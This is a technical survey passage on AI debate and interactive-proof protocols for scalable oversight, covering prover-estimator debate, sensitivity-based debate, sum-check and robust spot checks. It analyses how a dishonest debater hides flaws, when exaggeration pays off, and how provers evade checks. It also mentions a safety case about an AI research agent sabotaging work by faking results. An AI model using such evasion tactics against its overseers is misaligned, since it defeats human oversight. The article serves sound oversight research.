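Alice must also know what she is talking about. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to her. A decomposition is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if there is a single strategy A in 𝒜 that, on at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions x, meets two conditions:

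- A(x) = L(x), where L(x) is the right answer to the question.
- A(x, y) is the right answer to every subclaim y in the tree, down to the leaves.

This rules out an honest argument that contains a step Alice believes but can't resolve. Many expert judgments may be of this kind.

### The theorem and what it costs

Suppose the tree has depth d, each claim has q subclaims, and the question has n bits. The lemmas in the paper's appendix give two guarantees:

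- Completeness: if the decomposition is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each with probability at least 1 − γ, an honest Alice has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a fraction of at least 1 − 2γ of the questions. This holds against any Bob, whatever his computing power.

- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. He needs a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), which may consult Alice's strategy at each gate.

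In the software example, ρ is 2 and d is 1, so an honest Alice gets at least 1/4. An Alice who is right on only 60% of questions gets at most 0.15 plus η. The designer can make η smaller by allowing Bob more computing power.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If an honest argument is unstable, the protocol may fail to reward it, but Bob can still keep the reward for a false argument low.

Bob's circuit grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. A majority vote over 300 subclaims would be infeasible at a single node.

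The rewards also shrink with depth. With ten subclaims per claim, six levels and ρ = 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/16,384. η must be smaller than that to distinguish her from a less honest Alice, so the factor 1/η² alone exceeds 268 million, while the tree has only a million leaves. These bounds describe how the required work grows and may greatly overstate what Bob needs, but they don't show that the debate saves work on a tree of this size. They can fall below the number of leaves only if the tree is very deep and q is larger than ρ².

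When every step in a long chain must be right, the protocol does little better than a random audit. If Alice halves a chain of 1,024 steps ten times, ρ is 2 and her guaranteed reward is 1/2,048.

### Average rewards and a leader who moves first

The guarantee holds on average over the training questions, so the judge can't use it to tell who is right in a particular debate. If Alice is wrong about one rare kind of question, she loses only a small part of her average reward, even if those questions matter most.

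The guarantee also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice leads and Bob follows. Alice commits to a strategy, and Bob sees it and plays his best reply. Alice chooses the strategy that does best against that reply.

This order matters because the proof builds Bob from Alice's strategy. A different Alice may need a different Bob, and there may be no single Bob who does well against all of them. If Bob stops learning while Alice keeps changing, she may find false arguments that his probabilities don't account for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob for several updates for each update to Alice.

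If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice is wrong on only a small share of questions at any approximate equilibrium of this kind. The theorem puts this share below 4ε, where ε is a small error allowance, but the proof in the appendix gives 5ε. Under the 5ε bound, with ε = 1%, Alice could be wrong on almost one question in 20.

### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

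Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument. Or a protocol might be able to detect when debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. A debater can trust a long mathematical proof on these grounds, even if the proof is unstable when written out step by step.

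Irving agreed with her. He said the UK AI Security Institute, where he works, hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. He thought experiments since the first debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the institute, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. He wondered if Barnes had already known that the problem affected only completeness, or if she thought proving a small Bob exists was too weak to be useful. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also means ignoring honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post.

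Barnes seems to be right about this. The protocol removes the reward for hiding a flaw, which is a real advance over letting the claimant win whenever nobody finds the flaw. But the physicists' honest arguments were long chains of steps, and the protocol's guarantee is weakest for arguments of that kind.

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same rules of thumb. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

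### Making an argument stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of independent evidence, so that a few misleading pieces can't change the result. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

The difficulty is knowing whether the evidence is independent. Three newspapers may report the same event from a single agency story, and if the story is wrong, all three votes are wrong. The protocol can't check independence, so someone has to establish it by other means. Safety also depends on independence, because without it the majority vote may differ from the answer to the original question.

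### A safety case that depends on stability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it works.

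People don't know the true answers, so the sketch compares the agent's answers with the result of an imaginary full debate, in which a judge considers every branch. Training will only approximate that result, so the argument also needs the claims that the full debate would usually reach the right answer and that a slightly altered version would too. The second claim is the stability assumption. The authors don't yet know how to support it, so they leave the box for evidence blank.

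They argue that instability would make the system less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports. In the published protocol, Alice must answer yes or no, and the theorem limits only her average reward. A developer could tell from a low average that training had failed, but not which answers to throw away.

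The sketch also points out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't punish a debater for defining a word differently in different subclaims, as in the argument about the primes between 0 and 10. The authors hope a later protocol can combine the two methods. They don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind.

### Tests with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, appears to report the only published attempt to train language models with this protocol. Both debaters were copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and a majority of several checks decided each leaf.

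Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with three debates per question. The estimator learned after every round and the prover after every fifth, in line with the idea that the estimator should adapt to the prover.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better, and 120 rounds of training took four days.

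Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn from incentives that work in theory. They describe the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't separate the two. Testing a protocol that depends on good splits requires a model that can split a claim into relevant parts.

The training also differed from the protocol in an important way. In theory, the estimator learns by competing with the prover, and the judge sees only the leaf. In these experiments, the estimator learned from the judge models' verdicts on individual subclaims. The trees were also shallow, and none of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The results therefore show that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but they don't show whether it stops obfuscated arguments.

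Guan and Hou also describe a version in which a challenger picks the branch, but they report results only for training the prover-estimator version and for an untrained copy of it. Most other experiments do not descend a tree of claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, two debaters argue for assigned statements over three rounds and may not concede, and then the judge picks a winner.

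The descent itself has therefore hardly been tested with language models. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and wants success to mean getting the right answer very reliably, not just beating a baseline. Pfau suggests debating whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau isn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

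## Sensitivity-based debate: choosing the branch at random

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the false subclaim, but he does need well-chosen probabilities, and the proof that they exist doesn't give a practical way to compute them. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob only has to do a calculation and make a random draw. Alice splits the claim and states an answer to every subclaim. Bob then randomly picks a branch to follow, with a higher chance of picking subclaims that matter more to the result.

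Their example is an AI agent, Alice, that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Many of her decisions have several defensible options. She is also expected to follow obvious but unstated rules, such as not calculating statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole project directly, so Alice defends it claim by claim. For instance, she might claim that most published papers on a subject support her choice of statistical model.

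### One round

The parties agree beforehand on the number of rounds, d, and on a limit for how sensitive a claim may be to its subclaims. Alice then answers the main question, and each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. She loses if these answers, combined by the aggregation rule, don't give the answer she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to her answers. If it is over the limit, she loses.
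3. Bob draws one of the subclaims at random, and the debate moves to it.

After d rounds, the judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

Alice must not be able to predict the draw, or her commitment would be worth nothing.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose Alice claims that a software change is safe to release. By the agreed rule, it is safe if a security review is sound and at least two of three test suites show that the code works. Alice says that all four subclaims are true.

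A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims changes the result. The security review is a sensitive block by itself. A single test suite isn't, because the other two still make a majority, but any two test suites together are.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how many sensitive blocks there are and how little they overlap. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B and make the total as large as possible:

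ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, Σ_{B ∋ i} w_B ≤ 1.

Under the last condition, the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim must add up to at most 1. In the example, the best choice is a weight of 1 for the security review and 1/2 for each of the three pairs of test suites. Each test suite is in two pairs, so its total is exactly 1. The weights add up to 2.5, which is ρ.

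If every weight must be 0 or 1, the same calculation gives ordinary block sensitivity, as *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here it is two, counting the review and one pair of test suites.

This kind of problem, a linear program, has a partner called its dual. The dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of on the blocks and makes their total as small as possible:

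ρ = min Σ_i t_i, where t_i ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ_{i ∈ B} t_i ≥ 1.

Every sensitive block must now contain subclaims with a total weight of at least 1. The review therefore needs a weight of 1, and 1/2 is enough for each test suite. The total is again 2.5, because the two programs always have the same optimal value. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing weight into the blocks and the second as hitting every block with weight on its elements.

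Bob divides each dual weight by their total to get his probabilities:

| Subclaim | Weight | Chance that Bob draws it |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | 1 | 40% |
| Each of the three test suites | 1/2 | 20% |

If the change isn't safe, either the review is unsound or at least two of the test suites don't show what Alice says. Either way, Bob has at least a 40% chance of drawing a false subclaim. If he drew each of the four subclaims with equal probability, he would catch a lie about the review only 25% of the time.

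The block weights describe the best way for Alice to hide a lie. Suppose she lies about the review 40% of the time and about each pair of test suites 20% of the time. Each of the four subclaims is then false 40% of the time, so Bob finds a lie 40% of the time whichever one he picks. If he doesn't know where the lie is and can pick only one subclaim, no method of choosing guarantees him more than a 1/ρ chance of finding it.

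Fractional block sensitivity comes from query complexity, which studies how many parts of an input an algorithm must read. There it is closely related to the number of entries a randomized verifier must read to check an untrusted proof. Li and colleagues point out that the condition used for robust computations in work on single-prover proofs is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

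### Papers and chains

Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the majority vote over published papers. With 99 papers, a majority is 50. The table shows ρ for two such votes and for an AND of q subclaims that Alice says are all true.

| What Alice says | Answers that must be wrong to change the result | Weight of each supporting subclaim | ρ | Chance that one draw finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
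| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 1/17 | 66/17, about 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All q subclaims of an AND are true | 1 | 1 | q | at least 1/q |

If Alice says 66 papers support the claim and the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her answers are wrong. Bob never needs to draw a paper that she says doesn't support the claim, because reversing that answer would only add to the majority.

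With a limit of 4, a majority of 66 papers is just large enough. With 65 papers, ρ would be 65/16, or about 4.06, and Alice would lose at once. She would also lose with 50 papers, even if all of them were correct.

Bob can prove an objection of this kind to the judge without discussing any of the papers. He lists sensitive blocks, with weights that satisfy the conditions and add up to more than the limit. For a majority of 50, he can list 50 single-paper blocks, each with a weight of 1. The judge only has to check that losing any one of those papers would leave 49.

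The sensitivity depends on the answers as well as the rule. If Alice says that an AND is false and names one false subclaim, the only sensitive block is that subclaim, so ρ is 1 and Bob always draws it. Arguing that a contract has a bad clause therefore takes fewer resources than arguing that it has none.

For votes and ANDs, symmetry gives the weights almost immediately. With an arbitrary rule for 99 subclaims, Bob might have to consider 2^99 − 1 blocks, so in practice the parties need simple rules or few subclaims.

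### Why a false claim gets caught

If Alice's answer to the main question is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the agreed limit. The proof of this main bound extends the lemma that a wrong parent has a wrong child.

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and passes both checks in a round. Let z be the list of answers she gives to the subclaims, g the list of correct answers, and B the set of subclaims on which they differ. The aggregation rule maps z to her wrong answer and g to the right one. Reversing her answers in B therefore changes the result, so B is a sensitive block.

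The subclaims in B must then have a total dual weight of at least 1, while all the subclaims have a total weight of at most ρ. Bob therefore has a chance of at least 1/ρ of drawing a subclaim from B. If he does, Alice is defending a wrong answer in the next round too, so the same argument applies. After d rounds, there is a chance of at least 1/ρ^d that she has either failed a check or reached a leaf where the judge will disagree with her.

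Alice can't improve her chances by adapting her answers, since the bound for each round holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument and never has to find out which subclaims are in B.

The chance of catching Alice in one debate can be small, so the parties have to repeat the debate and accept her answer only if she wins every time. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, and about 3,070 debates catch it with 95% probability. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves. The table shows how the number of debates depends on the limit for a tree of this depth.

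| Limit on ρ | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 312.5 million | about 936 million |
| 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion | about 28 billion |

In the last row, reading every leaf once would take less of the judge's time than the repeated debates, which often return to the same leaves.

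With ρ = 4, Alice answers 99 subclaims in each of a debate's five rounds, so she writes only about 1.5 million answers across 3,070 debates. In the full-transcript protocol, a person would judge at most one leaf, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion.

Each debate is a random leaf audit in which some leaves are more likely to come up than others. Bob would have the same chance of catching Alice if she wrote out the whole tree and he made the same draws, but the descent saves her the writing. His chance is much better than in an ordinary audit because the limit on ρ forces her to tell many lies. If every claim in the tree rests on 66 of 99 subclaims, a false claim at the top requires at least 17^5 false leaves, or about 1.4 million.

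### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that, for such a tree, any protocol that can only put questions to human judgment and see the answers needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρ^d.

They treat Bob and the judge as one checker that sees the whole tree and can talk with Alice as much as it likes. The checker can ask up to m questions about the leaves, and can choose each one after seeing the previous answers. They assume that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ when all the answers are correct.

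The proof compares a world where Alice's claim is true with one where it is false. The checker has some probability of asking about each leaf, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The researchers show that there is always a set of leaves that would change the top-level answer if people judged them differently, and that the probability of the checker asking about any leaf in this set is at most m/ρ^d.

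To find this set, they go down the tree from the top. At each claim, they choose a sensitive block of subclaims that receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's attention to that part of the tree. Such a block exists because if Alice picked blocks at random in proportion to their weights w_B, each subclaim would be in her block with probability at most 1/ρ. After all d levels, the set of leaves they reach receives at most 1/ρ^d of the attention.

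In the other world, people give the opposite answers on those leaves and the same answers everywhere else. Alice's claim is false in this world, but she says the same things as in the first. The checker can't tell the two worlds apart unless it asks about one of the changed leaves. To be right at least 95% of the time in both worlds, it must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 922 questions, compared with about 3,070 for the protocol.

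In the full-transcript protocol, people answer at most one question, but the challenger has to predict what they would say about the leaves until it finds an error. The lower bound also counts those predictions as questions, so it doesn't contradict that protocol. Here too, if Bob can predict people's answers, he can check most of the 3,070 leaves himself and send the judge only one he thinks is wrong. The bound therefore applies to the total work of checking and doesn't determine how little of it people have to do.

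The bound also depends on the following assumptions:

- Every leaf asks a different question. If all 99 subclaims of an AND asked the same question, one answer would settle them all.

- Human judgment is a black box, so an answer to one question says nothing about the answer to another. Real judgments are more regular than this. A lawyer who accepts one clause will probably accept another with nearly the same wording, and a protocol might be able to use that.

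- The tree is fixed, and the right answer is whatever the tree gives. Another argument for the same claim might be less sensitive, and the theorem doesn't say how hard it is to find one.

Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption. Interactive proofs for ordinary programs do much better because the parties can use the program's internal structure. The researchers think it implausible that anyone could use the internal structure of human judgment, since that would mean reading the code behind it. They hope that some weaker assumption will help.

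### What honesty is worth

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. If Alice answers correctly, knows the answers to the subclaims and has an argument within the limit, she wins every debate against any Bob. If her answer is false, Bob can almost certainly catch her by following his instructions in enough debates. Unlike the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate, this guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob's instructions are the same for every Alice.

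This makes the protocol much easier to use. Nobody has to train Bob, since a small program can calculate the weights and draw the numbers. A developer can also use the result to decide whether to accept one particular answer.

In a single debate, though, choosing at random may not be Bob's best strategy. If he knows which subclaim is false, he should choose it, and he would then catch Alice far more often than once in 1,024 debates. The rules could safely allow this, because an honest Alice wins whichever branch he chooses. Bob would then use what he knows and choose at random when he knows nothing. The guarantee covers only the random choices, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol can gain more from a Bob who is as capable as Alice.

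Rare catches are also a problem in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if Bob picks each branch with equal probability, a developer may have to run q^d debates before he catches a flaw. The calculated weights reduce this to about ρ^d. But with ρ = 4 and d = 5, a model that always lies may still win 1,023 out of 1,024 debates.

The limit on sensitivity can even encourage lying. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's claim. If she says so, she loses immediately. If she says that 66 do, her claim is still true, but 16 of her answers are false. Bob draws one of those false answers 24% of the time and then has at least a 1 in 256 chance of exposing it over the remaining four rounds. His overall chance of catching her is therefore at least about 1 in 1,056 per debate, so 3,070 debates would catch her about 95% of the time. A single debate would probably reward her for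 exaggerating, so training needs either many debates per answer or a very large penalty for a lie that Bob exposes.

Repeating the debate also gives honest claimants more chances to lose through the judge's mistakes. In the theory, people's answers define what is correct, so an answer that everyone gives every time counts as correct even if it is factually wrong. But if a judge gives a stray wrong answer to 1% of questions, an honest Alice will lose about 31 of 3,070 debates, and one loss is enough to reject her claim. If five people instead decide each disputed leaf by majority vote, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting an honest claim over all 3,070 debates falls to about 3%.

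Independence is hard to guarantee, and a majority of 66 papers gives no protection if the same bias affects how people judge all of them. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the full tree give the wrong answer, even without a protocol's shortcuts. He was particularly worried about using these methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

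### When every step matters

An argument in which every step must be right gains nothing from this protocol. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps. Alice can arrange them in several ways:

| Arrangement | ρ | Rounds | Chance of catching one false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 steps at once | 1,024 | 1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 32 groups of 32 steps | 32 | 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| repeated splits into four | 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |
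| repeated halving | 2 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |

Together, ρ and d limit how many steps an argument can have that must all be right. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the limit is 1,024, though an argument may have billions of leaves if it still holds despite many errors. A chain of 1,024 steps that must all be right would need about 3,070 debates, so the judge would do better to read the steps.

The budget stops the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. That argument is an AND over ranges of possible factors, so after five rounds Alice can have at most 1,024 ranges. Each would still contain more than 10^300 candidates. The bound assumes the judge can settle any claim that reaches the bottom, so a claimant who runs out of rounds with an uncheckable claim has to lose.

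The physics debates are a harder case. The honest trees, as far as the researchers drew them, were small enough for a judge to read every leaf. But the judge had to be almost certain about each leaf, and picking one at random doesn't make it any easier to judge.

Li and colleagues think it natural to reject very sensitive arguments when each step depends on an imprecise human judgment. This is reasonable if people are often wrong. If each step in a chain of 1,024 independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 0.003% chance of being right. But if each step has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole chain is 99.9% likely to be right. The protocol accounts only for how the steps combine, so it treats these two chains the same.

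It can therefore reject sound arguments, and mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Barnes said in her comments on prover-estimator debate that its stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The newer protocol allows short proofs of this kind, but each necessary step adds more checking.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer can check every step, and using debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups.

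Many important claims seem to belong to neither. A contract is safe only if none of its clauses has a loophole, and a program is secure only if no part of it contains a backdoor. One exception makes such a claim false, and deciding whether a clause or function is harmless may take human judgment that nobody can write in Lean. The full-transcript protocol is a better choice for a contract of 3,000 clauses, because Alice can write out every step. She may not be able to do that for a very large program, and neither protocol offers a check that takes little work.

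Alice may sometimes be able to replace a sensitive argument with a more robust one. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also expected exceptions, such as a model's knowledge of how to translate a language it learned without any translated texts. She thought the key question was how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is lying. An argument can be robust and still too large to explore.

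Irving mentioned that rewriting a problem using polynomials over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) can produce independent evidence for any claim. He called this a silly way to meet the conditions of prover-estimator debate, which exclude it by requiring Alice to know the answer to every subclaim. An AI system that can defend a contract clause by clause may not know the answers to the algebraic questions that would replace the clauses.

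## Interactive proofs with a single prover

Rewriting a problem with polynomials, which Irving mentioned, can also let a judge do without a challenger. In a single-prover interactive proof, the judge asks the claimant, or prover, random questions and checks that the answers are consistent. Even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power, the judge catches a false claim with high probability. This works well for ordinary programs, but less well when some of the steps are human judgments.

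### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1990. It lets a judge check a sum over a huge number of cases without adding them up. This small example uses the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + xy + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers start again at 0 after 100.

| x | y | g(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
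| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

The four values add up to 7, but the prover claims 8.

In the first round, the judge asks the prover to add up the values of g for y = 0 and y = 1 and leave x as an unknown, X. The true answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 1. This equals 1 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1, which add up to 7, so a prover who claims a total of 8 can't send it. The prover sends 6X + 1 instead, which equals 1 at X = 0 and 7 at X = 1. The judge adds these, gets 8, and continues.

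The judge now picks a random number from 0 to 100. The prover's formula, 6X + 1, and the true one, 5X + 1, agree only at X = 0, so the prover has a 1 in 101 chance of getting away with the lie at this point. Suppose the judge picks 3. The prover's formula gives 19 and the true one gives 16, so the prover has to defend 19.

In the second round, x is 3 and the prover has to give a formula for g(3, Y). The correct formula is 4Y + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16. The prover needs a sum of 19, so it sends, say, 7Y + 6, whose values are 6 and 13. The judge picks another random number, 5, at which the prover's formula gives 41. The judge then computes g(3, 5) = 6 + 15 + 5 = 26 and rejects the claim because the two values differ.

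The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 2% overall. The judge can make this chance as small as they like by using a larger modulus. The modulus has to be prime, because otherwise two different lines can meet many times. For example, modulo 100, the lines 10X and 0 meet at ten values of X.

### Mixing the children into one claim

In the first round, the prover in effect stated a sum for each of two children, 1 for x = 0 and 7 for x = 1. Only the second sum was false, and in a descent the challenger would have to know that and pick x = 1.

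The random point r combines both children into a single claim:

(1 − r) × (sum for x = 0) + r × (sum for x = 1).

For r = 3, the prover's sums give −2 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 19. An error in one child changes this mixture for every value of r except one, and errors in both children cancel for at most one value, so the judge doesn't have to know which child is wrong.

The difference becomes enormous in a large tree. The table assumes a sum over 2^20 cases, with one wrong value.

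| How the parties choose where to look | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| A challenger who knows the wrong child picks it | 0 |
| The judge picks a child by coin flip at every level | 1,048,575 in 1,048,576 |
| The judge picks a random point, modulo a prime near 2^61 | less than 1 in 10^17 |

The last row assumes that the polynomial has no powers higher than one in any variable, as in the example.

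Sum-check would defeat the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. The judge can turn "x divides RSA-2048" into a polynomial and ask for its sum over all possible factors between 1 and the square root. A prover who says there are none is claiming a total of 0 when the true total is 1, and will almost certainly fail, even if nobody knows the factor. But an honest prover who claims a total of 1 has to send correct formulas, and the protocol doesn't provide a feasible way to find them. The obvious way is to go through about 2^1024 candidates.

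### Layer by layer through a circuit

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised a protocol in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. It applies sum-check to a circuit whose gates form layers, each taking its inputs from the layer below.

A layer's gate values define a polynomial that equals each gate's value at that gate's number, written in binary digits, and also has values at other points. Let V be the polynomial for one layer and W the polynomial for the layer below. If every gate adds or multiplies two numbers, then

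V(z) = Σ_{a,b} [add(z, a, b) · (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(z, a, b) · W(a) · W(b)].

The sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the lower layer. At the gates themselves, add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of a and b and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Both extend to other points as polynomials. A claim about one layer is therefore a claim about a sum over the layer below, and the parties proceed as follows:

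1. The prover states the circuit's output, which is a claim about V at one point.
2. The parties run sum-check on the formula. At the end, the judge has two random points, a and b, and needs to know W at both. The prover states the two values, and the judge works out the rest from the circuit's wiring.
3. The judge draws a line through a and b, and the prover gives a formula for W along it. The judge checks that the formula matches the two stated values and picks a random point on the line. This leaves one claim about the lower layer.
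4. They repeat this for each layer down to the input, which the judge knows and can evaluate.

In the descent through a logic circuit described earlier, the parties take turns choosing one gate to follow, whereas here the judge follows a mixture of all the gates in a layer. A false claim about the output almost certainly leads to a false claim about the next layer, and eventually about the input.

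For a circuit of depth D with n input bits, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to D, and the judge's time roughly in proportion to n + D. The number of gates contributes only logarithmic factors. The wiring must be regular enough for a small program to describe, or the judge would have to read the whole circuit.

### When a step is a human judgment

At the end of the sum-check example, the judge had to evaluate g(3, 5), although x and y were supposed to be 0 or 1. This was easy because the judge had a formula for g. Suppose instead that 0, 1, 2 and 4 are a lawyer's scores for four clauses of a contract. There is no clause numbered (3, 5) to show the lawyer. The judge can still calculate the value from the four scores:

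8 × 0 − 10 × 1 − 12 × 2 + 15 × 4 = 26.

But the judge needs all four scores to do this. For a million clauses it would generally need a million scores, and it could then add them up itself.

A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever oracle the computation consults. Sum-check doesn't relativize because it needs a formula for every step, but the 2018 debate result does because its final check is a question the judge can ask. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), researchers turned to debate partly because it relativizes, and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that a proof system must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

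Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no efficient interactive proof works for all computations with an oracle, so a cleverer protocol can't remove the problem in general. Chen and colleagues explain the result with a computation whose output depends on all of its many oracle answers being right, which means the judge would have to check them all.

Suppose a lawyer would reject just one clause in a million-clause contract, but the prover behaves as if the lawyer would accept them all. As in the lower bound for sensitivity-based debate, the judge can detect the lie only by asking about that clause. With 100 questions, it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Cryptography doesn't help, since the prover can commit to the false answer as easily as to a true one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such impossibility results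 hold even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the computation or the oracle. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the majority still supports it after any 16 answers change, so the vote is ε-robust for ε = 16/99, or about 16%.

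If a robust computation gives the wrong output, many of its oracle answers must be wrong, so a few random checks will probably find one. When at least 10% of the answers are wrong (ε = 10%), 20 checks miss all of them at most about 12% of the time, and 44 checks less than 1% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the total number of oracle queries.

The judge also has to know that the program would really have asked those questions. Otherwise the prover could replace an awkward question with an easy one and answer it truthfully. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works like this:

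1. The prover runs the program and keeps a list of all its questions and answers. The parties then run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge needs to see only a few entries of the list. If the list is far from any that would give the claimed output, the judge will probably reject it.
2. The prover reveals the entries the judge wants, and the judge puts those questions to the oracle.
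3. The prover uses the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to show that the program would have asked those questions. This part involves no oracle, so the earlier difficulty doesn't arise.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A program may also choose its later questions based on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues explain why adding a second proximity proof does not establish that the later questions follow from the earlier answers. The proof shows only that they follow from some list of answers close to the true one. Many lists are close, and the prover can choose among them after seeing which entries the judge wants.

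Suppose a program asks whether each of 1,000 papers is sound. It shuffles the accepted papers by a fixed rule that depends on exactly which papers it accepted, pairs them up, and asks whether the papers in each pair agree. If most pairs agree, it reports that the field agrees. About 70% of pairs agree however the program shuffles them, so a few wrong answers won't change the result. But dropping a single accepted paper changes almost every pair.

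A dishonest prover wants to show that the field disagrees, and the judge asks to see 20 of the pairs. The prover looks for five answers about soundness to change so that the resulting 20 pairs all disagree. There are about 8 trillion ways to change five answers out of 1,000. If the resulting pairs are effectively random, about one way in 29 billion works, so the prover has nearly 300 to choose from. The judge checks the 20 pairs with the oracle and finds that they do disagree. If it also checks 20 answers about soundness, it misses all five wrong ones about 90% of the time.

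A known problem is that the prover can wait to see the branch before fixing its answers. Chen and colleagues solve this by having the prover send a checksum for each level of questions before the judge asks for anything. A checksum is a short summary that at most one list close to the true list can match.

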